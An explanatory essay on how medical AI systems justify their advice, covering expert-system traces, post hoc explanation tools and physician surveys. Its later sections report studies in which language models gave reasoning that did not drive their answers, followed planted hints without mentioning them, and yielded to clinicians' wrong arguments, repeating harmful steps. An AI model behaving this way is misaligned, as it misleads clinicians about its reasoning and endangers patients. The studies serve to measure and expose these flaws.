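For a disease that affects one patient in eleven, *k* is 10, so if one finding has a factor of 0.7, the other can be no higher than about 0.04. The 0.7 and 0.4 in the example above exceed the limit however common the disease is, because they add up to more than 1. The experts who supplied MYCIN's numbers had no reason to notice this, since they judged each rule separately.

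So a physician can't tell from a figure of 0.82 how common the infection is, or whether the two rules behind it rely on much the same finding. The experts also mixed the likelihood of a diagnosis with the danger of missing it, so she can't tell how much of the number reflects each. She would do better to treat it as a guide to which rules mattered than as the odds that the diagnosis is right.

Adams accepted that MYCIN performed well despite all this. He thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he warned that the method would do less well in many other fields. Shortliffe himself later co-wrote a critique with Heckerman. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* argues that belief networks, which represent the links between uncertain facts as explicit probabilities, overcome many of the method's limitations.

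### What the trace leaves out

MYCIN interprets WHY only as a question about which rule needs the fact it has requested and which goal that rule serves. If a physician who types WHY wants to know something else, the program cannot answer her.

A clinician may also want to know why a rule is true. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by the kind of support they have, and many need little justification. Some identify an organism by its known properties, some follow from definitions, and some rest on common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. Causal rules are harder to explain. For example, the rule that links steroids to *E. coli* in meningitis holds because steroids weaken the body's control over bacteria that normally live in it. The trace cannot show this reason because the rule does not include it.

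A clinician may also want to know why the program asks its questions in a particular order. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient lives in crowded conditions. The rule behind the question first requires that the infection is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then uses crowding as a sign of one particular bacterium. Whoever wrote the rule was narrowing the diagnosis from the general to the specific, as a specialist would. But the rule records this plan only in the order of its premises, so MYCIN cannot explain why it established meningitis first.

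In other places the order has no medical meaning. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. It may ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is 543. A physician could easily take the early question to mean that the program suspects alcoholism, and nothing in the trace would show her otherwise.

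### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a dose

Swartout thought the reasons were missing because programmers know them when they write a program, but the program can run without them. He tried to preserve them with XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program itself and kept a record of how it did so. His test case was the digitalis program whose users he had recorded.

XPLAIN began with two bodies of knowledge. A domain model held facts about cause and effect. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm disturbance. A set of domain principles covered what to do. One principle was that a patient should receive less of a drug if they have a finding that makes the drug's harmful effect worse.

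An automatic programmer, which Swartout called the Writer, started with the goal of giving digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compared the principle with the domain model and found that low potassium and high calcium both fitted the principle. For each, it wrote code to check the patient and reduce the dose. It saved the whole tree of goals, which Swartout called the refinement structure.

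When a physician asks why the finished program needs the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN traces the question back to the principle that produced it and fills in the medical facts. It explains that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same tendency in the heart, which may lead to fibrillation, so the program will lower the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

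A user who tried the earlier program in 1979 thought its target for the amount of digitalis in the body was "a little lower than I anticipated". With a trace, that user could check that the program had read the potassium level correctly and applied its reduction. With XPLAIN's answer, a physician can also consider whether the danger applies to this patient. If she is already correcting the potassium, the reason for the lower dose may soon no longer apply.

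She can also examine how the program treats two dangers at once. Swartout's system reduces the dose separately for each, so a patient with low potassium and high calcium gets two reductions. He notes that in another domain one reduction might cover both. A physician who suspected that the second reduction was excessive would have a specific medical point to look up, one she would be unlikely to find from a list of multiplied factors.

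XPLAIN's answers justify the direction of a dose change better than its size. In the printed dialogue, the physician learns why low potassium calls for less digitalis, but not why the dose should fall by a particular amount. The system rewrote major parts of the old program but was small, covering only three causes of digitalis sensitivity, the third being damage to the heart muscle. Swartout's paper presents sample dialogues as evidence but reports no test of whether physicians who read them chose better doses.

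He at first planned to write the record of reasons by hand because he expected automatic programming to be too hard. He later conjectured that the main difficulty in both tasks was representing the knowledge, so solving one would make the other much easier. This may explain why justifications take more work than traces, because someone has to enter the causes and principles as well as the rules.

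### NEOMYCIN and the plan of a diagnosis

Clancey and his colleagues dealt with the order of questions by separating the strategy from the medical rules. Their program, NEOMYCIN, has tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding, and metarules that determine when to carry out each one. Hasling and colleagues count 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which refers to medicine. For instance, one strategy is to ask a general question before a specific one, which a mechanic could do as well as a physician.

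The same two commands work on this plan. NEOMYCIN's sample patient has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When the program asks about fever and the user types WHY, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When it later asks whether she has been in hospital recently, it explains that it is looking generally into her medical history to complete the diagnostic information. MYCIN would have had to present both questions as steps in some medical rule.

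HOW reports what the program has done, what it is doing and what it will do next. When the physician asks how NEOMYCIN is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis, the program lists the evidence it has used: risk factors for the disease, certain neurological signs, and weakened defences against infection. It also reports that its current question is about granulomas, small clusters of inflamed tissue that make tuberculosis more likely. The physician can also ask to see all the hypotheses under consideration.

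Suppose NEOMYCIN favours a viral cause and the physician suspects tuberculosis. She can check whether the program pursued tuberculosis and, if so, what evidence it looked for. If she has a relevant result that the program did not look for, she has found a gap in its investigation. MYCIN's trace could show her which rules had failed, but she would have had to reconstruct the search from them.

This kind of explanation is more useful for judging a diagnosis than for judging a single inference. NEOMYCIN shows the clinician that granulomas make tuberculosis more likely, but even a complete search can lead to a wrong conclusion if one of the medical rules is wrong. Hasling and colleagues also report that users in trials had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy, though they give no figures. They left for later work the question of why the metarules come in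 a particular order and what justifies them.

They also learned that the program could not explain any action hidden in ordinary code, so they had to rewrite two of MYCIN's basic functions, for acquiring new data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules.

### Causal rules for different readers

Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype gave reasons for its advice, with some control over how many of them a user saw. It linked medical concepts with causal rules and rated each concept for complexity (how advanced it was) and importance (how much it mattered to the explanation).

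The program took the user's self-rated expertise as a lower limit on complexity, normally set the upper limit two points higher, and mentioned the concepts that fell within that range. It always included the two ends of a chain. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, however simple or advanced the concept was. The chain from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones shows how this works:

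| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3 | Shown at expertise 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger in cells) | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Breakdown of bone | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
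| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

At level 6, high blood calcium appears only because it is important, since it is too simple to fall within the range of 6 to 8. Without that exception, a knowledgeable user would have read a list of details that omitted the central fact.

A physician who disagrees with a conclusion can probably learn more from how the prototype explains reasoning from effects to causes. Diseases cause findings, but a diagnostic program has to reason from findings to diseases. In Wallis and Shortliffe's example, the program treats increased bilirubin, a product of broken-down red blood cells, in the fluid around a fetus as evidence of hemolysis, the destruction of the fetus's red cells. When a user asks why, the program first explains how hemolysis raises bilirubin in the fluid.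 It then warns that the reverse inference is less certain and lists other possible causes: the mother's blood may have entered the fluid through an injury or an earlier amniocentesis, in which a clinician draws off fluid with a needle.

An explanation that names other possible causes of a finding is unusually helpful because it shows the physician why the program might be wrong. If she had not expected hemolysis, she can ask whether the patient has had an injury or an amniocentesis. An ordinary trace would have shown her only the rule and its certainty factor.

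The prototype still can't show her how likely each cause is. In an invented example of 1,000 pregnancies, 20 involve hemolysis, all with increased bilirubin, and another 30 have increased bilirubin because of the mother's blood. Increased bilirubin then indicates hemolysis in only 20 of 50 cases, even though hemolysis always raises it. The program would need data on how common each cause is to make this calculation, but Wallis and Shortliffe point out that such data are seldom available and vary from place to place. They relied on experts' estimates instead.

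### Correct traces of wrong rules

All these systems can faithfully explain bad advice. If the expert who wrote Rule 036 had named the wrong organism, MYCIN would apply the rule, reach the wrong conclusion and print an accurate account of its reasoning. Scott, Clancey and colleagues saw this partly as an advantage in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), since an expert who checked the reasoning might discover that a rule needed refinement. That works if the reader already knows enough to recognise the error.

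Justifications don't remove the problem, and in XPLAIN they could make it harder to see, because the Writer uses the same principles to produce the program and to explain it. A mistaken principle would lead to mistaken code wherever the Writer applied it, and each explanation would agree with the code. The physician would have to notice the medical error or check another source.

Even when every rule is correct, a physician may lose track of the reasoning, because MYCIN explained only one step at a time. Wallis and Shortliffe observe that a user who wanted the overall line of reasoning had to ask for every rule involved. Users could add a number to the WHY command to get a summary of several steps at once, but they seldom did.

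One of the printed sessions shows the effort involved. The user asks whether MYCIN obtained the patient's blood count. The program replies that it had no reason to, because only Rule 109 would have used the result. The user asks about Rule 109 and learns that it would have been used only if the program had been trying to decide whether the organism was a contaminant. The user asks why the program didn't need to decide that, and gets a list of six rules that includes Rule 109. The user picks another rule and learns that it failed because the suspected organisms did not include a *Corynebacterium* other than the species that causes diphtheria. A further question confirms that MYCIN had identified the organism as probably *E. coli*. Each answer is correct, but a physician with a sick patient might reasonably have given up after the second.

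MYCIN also had no memory of the conversation, so the user had to name the organism or culture again in each question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

Shortening the chain can hide how uncertain it is. Wallis and Shortliffe gave a certainty factor to each of the seven links between parathyroid glands and kidney stones. Most are 0.9 or 1, but the link from bone breakdown to high blood calcium is only 0.6, and the one from urinary calcium to stones is 0.5. Multiplying the seven factors, as MYCIN does, gives about 0.22. A beginner sees two confident sentences that don't show either of the weak links.

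## How systems that learn from data explain their advice

Suppose a hospital installs a large neural network that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis using millions of numbers fitted to data. To produce one estimate, the network multiplies the patient's lactate, blood pressure and other results by some of those numbers, adds the products, applies simple functions to the sums, and repeats these steps through many layers.

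No step in the network's arithmetic means "this patient may be in shock", so, unlike MYCIN, the network has no rule to print when a physician asks WHY.

Most explanations of learned models are therefore post hoc. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as the most widely used tools in medicine. SHAP and LIME score the model's inputs, and Grad-CAM highlights parts of an image. Other systems show the clinician similar past patients, and language models write their reasons in prose.

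### Scores for each input

A clinician who opens a sepsis alert might see "lactate +30, blood pressure +20". SHAP calculates scores like these using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats the patient's findings as the players and the difference between her estimated risk and a baseline as the payoff.

In this invented example, the model uses only two findings:

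| Findings given to the model | Estimated risk of sepsis |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 10% |
| High lactate alone | 30% |
| Low blood pressure alone | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

The patient has both, so there are 50 percentage points to divide. The method adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the rise that it causes. It then averages the credits:

| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to blood pressure |
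| --- | --- | --- |
| Lactate first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| Blood pressure first | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Ten findings can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually doesn't try them all. It also needs a value to replace each finding it leaves out. Typical values from healthy people give a lower baseline than values from an emergency department, so the same patient will get different scores depending on which are used.

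The scores show the clinician which facts to check first. If lactate contributed most and the blood sample sat on a bench for two hours, she can repeat the test. She might also notice an input that the system shouldn't use, such as the time someone ordered the test.

But the scores don't show how the findings interact. Lactate alone adds 20 points and low blood pressure alone adds 10, but together they add 50, and the method splits the extra 20 equally between them. Suppose she discovers that the low blood pressure reading came from a faulty cuff. She might subtract its score of 20 points and conclude that the risk is 40%, when the model's estimate without low blood pressure is 30%. If the hospital's alarm sounds at 35%, she would wrongly conclude that the alarm was justified. A second model that gave 40% for lactate alone, 30% for low blood pressure alone and 60% for both would produce the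 same two scores, even though the findings don't interact in that model.

A contrastive explanation would help the clinician more. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* describes it as an explanation that identifies the most influential features and the values that would have led to a different result. For example, "With normal blood pressure, the estimate would be 30%" would answer her question.

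Neither kind of explanation shows her why the lactate is high. Lactate rises in sepsis, but also after a seizure, in liver failure and with some drugs. If the model has no input for seizures, it will give lactate the same 30 points even if the patient had a seizure an hour ago. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that SHAP and LIME show which features most influenced a prediction, but not the associations the model has learned.

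LIME instead gets its scores by making many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple formula to the results. The formula may fit badly, and a fresh set of copies may give different scores. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports concerns about the fidelity and stability of all three popular tools, and notes that they often don't show the user how uncertain the explanation is.

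### Highlighted regions of an image

The simplest way to make a heat map is to cover part of an image and measure how the model's prediction changes. *Development of a Prognostic AI-Monitor for Metastatic Urothelial Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy* describes this for a model that predicted patients' outcomes from CT scans. The researchers set one patch of the scan to zero, ran the model again, and recorded the absolute difference between the two predictions. They repeated this across the whole scan and coloured each place by its difference. Because the differences are absolute, the map doesn't show whether a bright patch made the prognosis better or worse.

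Grad-CAM measures how strongly the prediction would respond to small changes in the network's last image-processing layer, without hiding any part of the image. It shows the result as colour over the image. The layer divides the image into a coarse grid, often only seven squares by seven, so one square may cover several centimetres of a chest X-ray.

A heat map can show that a model has relied on the wrong part of an image. If the map for a pneumonia prediction highlights a metal marker in the corner of the film, the radiologist has good reason to ignore the prediction. Clinicians who reviewed 100 maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and found visible attention to artefacts in 9%. These results are encouraging, but the model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review can't show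 how often a map exposes a wrong answer (*s* in the earlier calculation). If anything, it hints at *f*, because a clinician who rejected every prediction with a suspicious map would have rejected up to 9 right answers in 100.

Heat maps also did consistently worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities on chest X-rays, in a comparison summarised in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

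Even a well-placed map may not help much when a clinician disagrees with the model's recommendation. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia at the base of the left lung, but the radiologist thinks the shadow there is fluid. The map highlights the base of the left lung, where the radiologist was already looking, but doesn't help determine whether the shadow is pneumonia or fluid.

### Similar past patients

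A system can also justify its advice by example. It might show the physician that the three past patients most like hers all had sepsis. One method searches the records for patients whose data produce a similar list of numbers partway through the network's calculation. This explanation is post hoc, because the network did not use those patients to reach its answer. Designers can also build the comparison into the model, so that resemblance to stored cases determines the output. Barnett and colleagues (2021), cited in *The Allure of Simplicity*, built a case-based model of this general kind for masses on mammograms.

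Clinicians already reason from cases, so an explanation based on similar cases is familiar to them. The physician can open the three records and check whether the patients were like hers in the ways that matter. If all three had recently had surgery and hers has not, she has a specific reason to doubt the advice. If the display shows how close each match is, she can also see when even the nearest case is very different from hers, which means the model was not trained on patients like hers.

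The model's measure of similarity may differ from the clinician's. Two X-rays can score as similar because they came from the same portable scanner. Three cases are also very few. If half of all such patients had sepsis, three chosen at random would all have had it one time in eight, and a system that shows only cases agreeing with its prediction would show three sepsis cases every time it predicted sepsis.

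Outcomes also need careful interpretation. Three similar patients may have recovered on gentamicin, but their records don't show what would have happened on penicillin. Their physicians may have chosen gentamicin because they thought these patients were sicker, or because the hospital habitually used it.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model is a learned model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A physician can ask one for a diagnosis and its reasons, and it will reply in a consultant's vocabulary. It produces both the diagnosis and the reasons by predicting text. Unlike MYCIN's trace, a language model's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, comes with no guarantee that the answer depended on it.

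*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness, meaning whether a model's stated reasons caused its answer, the clearest gap in how researchers test large language models for medicine. Checking that the reasons are accurate and complete can't close this gap, because they can be both without having caused the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

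Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, with a quotation from the question to support each step. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. They removed the clinical concepts that each model had cited, and 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. One model cited the baby's facial features among its reasons, but gave the same answer when the researchers deleted them. Its answer changed when they deleted the heart defect.

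These percentages probably make the models look less faithful than they are. If a patient has three findings that each point to the same diagnosis, deleting one should not change a good physician's answer either, even if all three influenced her. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound. The same problem affects the most striking result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, that cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models take shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards, but the difference could also arise because easy questions, which models usually get right, tend to contain several clues that agree.

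Models that answered more consistently also scored lower on faithfulness. Random variation in the answers could explain part of this result. A model that often changes its answer for no reason will also change it often after a deletion, and the test will count those changes as evidence that the deleted concept mattered.

In a different experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. The other two models almost never did, so a user would have seen medical reasons for the answer but not the hint that had changed it.

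Researchers still disagree about how far to generalise from such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one position in its title, but a paper it cites argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

A clinician can most safely use the model's stated reasons as a list of claims to check. If the model writes that the patient's kidney function rules out gentamicin, she can check the kidney function and the dosing guidance. What she finds will be useful even if that claim played no part in producing the recommendation. But if the claim is wrong, the recommendation may still be right, and the model might have recommended the same thing if the patient's kidneys were healthy.

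Asking a second model for confirmation may not help much either. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Some of that gap may come from different wording for the same idea, but when two models reach the same diagnosis for unrelated reasons, their agreement doesn't confirm the reasoning of either one.

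### When the clinician argues back

If a physician told MYCIN that she preferred penicillin, it compared her choice with its own using the same rules as before, whereas a language model may simply agree with her.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. They ran each case 20 times per condition. In the first experiment, the models received the case either alone or with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The researchers told them to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

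An expert's list that included the right diagnosis raised the share of the models' answers containing that diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain surely came from copying. A list without the right diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The misleading lists also proposed harmful next steps, and the models repeated many of them as their own. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that reviewers had rated potentially fatal at least once in 20 runs.

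The second experiment is closer to a discordant recommendation. The model chose a diagnosis, and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one, which was the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong and a plausible wrong one if it had been right.

The table gives the results for five of the versions. The last column shows how likely the clinician is to be right once the model has changed its answer to agree with her. It applies the results to the invented example from earlier, in which she was right in 31% of her disagreements with the program.

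| Model | Gave way when clinician was right | Gave way when clinician was wrong | Chance she is right after it gives way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 31% |
| Qwen3 without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 36% |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 65% |

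GPT-4o's agreement is no use to a clinician, because it would have agreed with her anyway. Agreement from GPT-5 with extended reasoning is of some use, but it also kept about three-quarters of its wrong answers when the clinician had the right one. If it keeps its answer when she disagrees, her chance of being right falls only from 31% to 26%.

These calculations assume that the rates apply to her cases, but they may not. The wrong diagnoses in the table were hard to dismiss, and nearly all the models accepted weaker ones less often.

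Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, studied what makes an objection persuasive, using 308 multiple-choice questions and three models, GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. In one experiment they changed only the job title of the clinician who proposed an answer. When the clinician and the model disagreed, GPT-4o adopted a medical student's answer 2.0% of the time and a specialist's 12.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 3.5% and 14.4% of the time, and the effect was smaller for Qwen3.7-plus.

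Reasons had a much larger effect than rank. The researchers had GPT-4o write a plausible argument for each wrong option, then used these arguments against its own correct answers:

| Clinician's objection to GPT-4o | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Answer and senior title | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| Answer and supporting reasons | 93.5% | 31.2% |
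| Answer, title and reasons | 97.8% | 38.7% |

The reasons given for the correct answers came from the question set and were sound. GPT-4o accepted far more objections when they included reasons, but a change in its answer became weaker evidence that the objection was right. It was about 16 times as likely to accept a right objection as a wrong one when the objection gave only an answer, but only 3 times as likely when it also gave reasons. A physician who argues well will therefore often persuade the model, even when she is mistaken.

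GPT-4o gave way to wrong arguments in 97% of the trials by Lopez and colleagues but in at most 39% of these trials. Difficult case reports with a strong rival diagnosis are a harder test than exam questions, and the wording also differed, so no single rate describes how a model will behave on a ward.

Group pressure also changed GPT-4o's answers. When it was told that three physicians unanimously preferred a particular wrong answer, it abandoned 22.0% of its correct ones. A sentence stating that the current guideline supported its original answer cut this to 0.7%, although the model never consulted any guideline. Its stated confidence did not help identify the wrong decisions. In one high-risk condition, it averaged 91.5 out of 100 for wrong decisions and 92.0 for right ones.

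A physician who questions a recommendation should be careful not to reveal the answer she expects, as "Why not penicillin?" does. It would be better to get the model's analysis before mentioning penicillin, then ask for the strongest evidence for and against each drug. If the model changes its recommendation, she can ask which fact about the patient changed. If none did, she has learned very little from the new recommendation.

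Lopez and colleagues also recommend asking a model for its view first if it tends to conform. In their tests on three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input, and did not reduce the benefit of expert input. They also tried keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones. Neither group tested whether real clinicians made better or worse decisions after such conversations.

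### Showing the clinician where the system disagrees with itself

Another approach is to give the clinician several interpretations before she has to object. Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORAL*, built a system for psychiatric follow-up that uses data from patients' phones on sleep, movement and social contact, along with short questionnaires. It consists of several language-model agents, each with its own instructions and task:

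1. One agent summarises how the patient's past week differs from her usual pattern.
2. Four others separately assess what the change means for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, without seeing one another's conclusions. They can request more of the patient's history.
3. A coordinating agent combines the four assessments.
4. The four agents review the combined version and can object to it, for up to three rounds.

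The clinician first sees a summary. She can then open the separate assessments, the objections and the evidence cited for each.

The researchers tested CHORAL's predictions on data from 74 college students. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for students who would have a problem two weeks later and for those who would not, was 0.673. Assuming that nothing would change scored 0.672, but that assumption can never predict a deterioration, while CHORAL predicted 118 of 295. A single agent given the same summary predicted 104 and had a balanced accuracy of 0.639. Only 29% of CHORAL's warnings came true.

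Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians then each reviewed two cases with CHORAL and two with the single agent, and rated both on seven-point scales:

| Clinicians' rating of | Single agent | CHORAL | Significant after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| Finding grounds to challenge the system | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
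| Evidence for the clinical assessment | 4.75 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Tracing the supporting evidence | 5.20 | 5.55 | No |
| Setting priorities for follow-up | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |
| Low risk of inappropriate judgment | 5.32 | 5.43 | No |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 | No |

One participant said that the visible disagreements gave them "something concrete to challenge". Without visible disagreements, a clinician who doubted the conclusion had to work out alone which part of the reasoning was wrong. This is the most promising result in the study, and it is close to what a physician needs when a recommendation conflicts with their own judgment.

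But the ratings measure only how helpful the clinicians found the display. The researchers did not test whether the clinicians challenged the system's advice when it was wrong and accepted it when it was right. CHORAL also differed from the single agent in its retrieval, review and layout, so the visible disagreements may not account for all the improvement.

Another participant found it reassuring just to know that the answer had been "checked from several angles", without reading the exchanges. That reassurance is risky because all the agents run on the same language model and may share its mistakes. Koh and colleagues warn against treating the agents' agreement as independent confirmation.

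### Can these methods justify a single decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to make health workers trust AI, show how it reached decisions or reduce bias. People had hoped that explanations would do all three.

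Five years later, their criticism still applies to most of the explanations clinicians see. Input scores can hide interactions between inputs, heat maps can't distinguish between two diagnoses in the same part of an image, and language models now give fluent reasons that may have little to do with the answer. But the criticism is a weaker argument for showing clinicians no explanation at all. If a score leads a clinician to find a mislabelled blood sample, it has helped with an individual patient, even though it doesn't justify the recommendation.

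Explanations may be more dependable when many are examined together. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. One heat map that highlights the corner of an X-ray could be a fluke, but if 300 out of 1,000 highlight it, developers should find out what is there.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against requiring explanations of black-box systems, because doing so currently means adding a post hoc method. The alternative is a model interpretable by design, whose workings people can read before it is used on any patient. This would be easy for the invented sepsis model, because its four-row table of risks is the whole model. A physician who had the table could see the interaction at once, look up the estimate without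 low blood pressure, and ignore the Shapley scores.

Real models need many inputs. A table covering every combination of ten yes-or-no findings would have 1,024 rows, so designers restrict the model's form, for example by giving each finding a fixed number of points and adding them up. The points faithfully explain the score because the physician can do the same sum herself. The score loses accuracy if the findings interact strongly and the designers haven't allowed for it. Babic and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer black-box models because people believe they perform better in many health applications, particularly those using genetic data or images, where no single pixel means anything to a clinician.

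A readable model also has the weakness that Swartout and Clancey found in expert systems. The table shows that high lactate and low blood pressure together raise the estimate to 60%, but not why. It also has no row for a patient who has just had a seizure.

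## What clinicians say they want and what they do in practice

Throughout the 1970s, the researchers who built MYCIN assumed that physicians would want explanations. In 1980 they asked physicians, and *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports that the 146 who replied rated explanation highest among 15 things an advice program should be able to do.

### The Stanford survey

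Eighty-five of the physicians had registered for a tutorial on medical computing that Stanford held in August 1980, and they filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The researchers also wrote to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians who had not chosen to attend, and 61 (41%) replied. Nearly half of the combined sample had no experience with computers.

Physicians marked each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers scored from −2 to +2:

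| The program should | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
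| Not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to voice commands and not require typing | 0.26 |
| Not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
| Greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

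With 146 respondents, the gap between first and second place is probably too wide to be due to chance. Ratings differed little between academics and private practitioners, or between people who registered for the tutorial and those who did not.

The survey cannot show whether physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy. Both statements about accuracy said that a program should *never* make a mistake, and a physician who disagreed may simply have thought that this was too much to ask. Physicians were not asked whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist, or to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless conclude that physicians "will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. That is a prediction about behaviour, but the survey recorded opinions about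 programs that most of the respondents had presumably never used.

The survey also does not show what kind of explanation the physicians wanted. A physician who agreed that a program should explain its decisions might have wanted a trace, a medical justification, or just a list of the patient facts behind the advice.

The lowest score in the table was for making a program's advice the standard for acceptable practice, which suggests that respondents wanted to be able to overrule the program. Under such a standard, a physician who rejected the advice would have to defend her decision.

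The sample is limited because everyone in the second group had ties to Stanford, where MYCIN was built, and 88 of the 149 people approached did not reply. The researchers also chose the 15 statements to reflect design questions their field was already working on. Teach and Shortliffe are inconsistent about how far the results generalise. In a footnote they say they cannot extend them with certainty to physicians nationally, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

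Half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again after the tutorial. Their average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of the demands did not change. Teach and Shortliffe take this as a sign that physicians were serious about what they asked for. The tutorial may also have caused the rise, since it was taught by 15 people who were building such programs.

### Surveys of current systems

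Recent surveys have used different questions, so it is hard to say whether clinicians would still rank explanation first. In *AI and clinicians growing together*, Curiello, Chapman and Wyatt (2026) report a 2025 survey of 215 clinicians in the UK and Italy, about a third of them doctors. The survey covered benefits and hazards and did not have clinicians rate a list of requirements. The most common worry, reported by 78.6% of respondents, was that junior staff would follow a program's recommendations uncritically. Automation bias worried 67.0%, and 64.7% were concerned that developers had not tested the programs' effectiveness enough.

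*The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* reports a survey of 941 academic physicians in the United States, 144 of whom were not adopting AI. Among the reasons those 144 gave, 58.3% cited an insufficient understanding of AI and 56.3% cited distrust of its accuracy. A physician who doesn't understand AI may want a training course more than reasons for a particular recommendation, so the first figure may not measure demand for explanations.

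*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that more than 90% of physicians want thorough information about how developers have validated a system. That information includes evidence of efficacy, performance data and safeguards against bias as well as transparency about decisions, so the figure would include a physician who cared only about efficacy.

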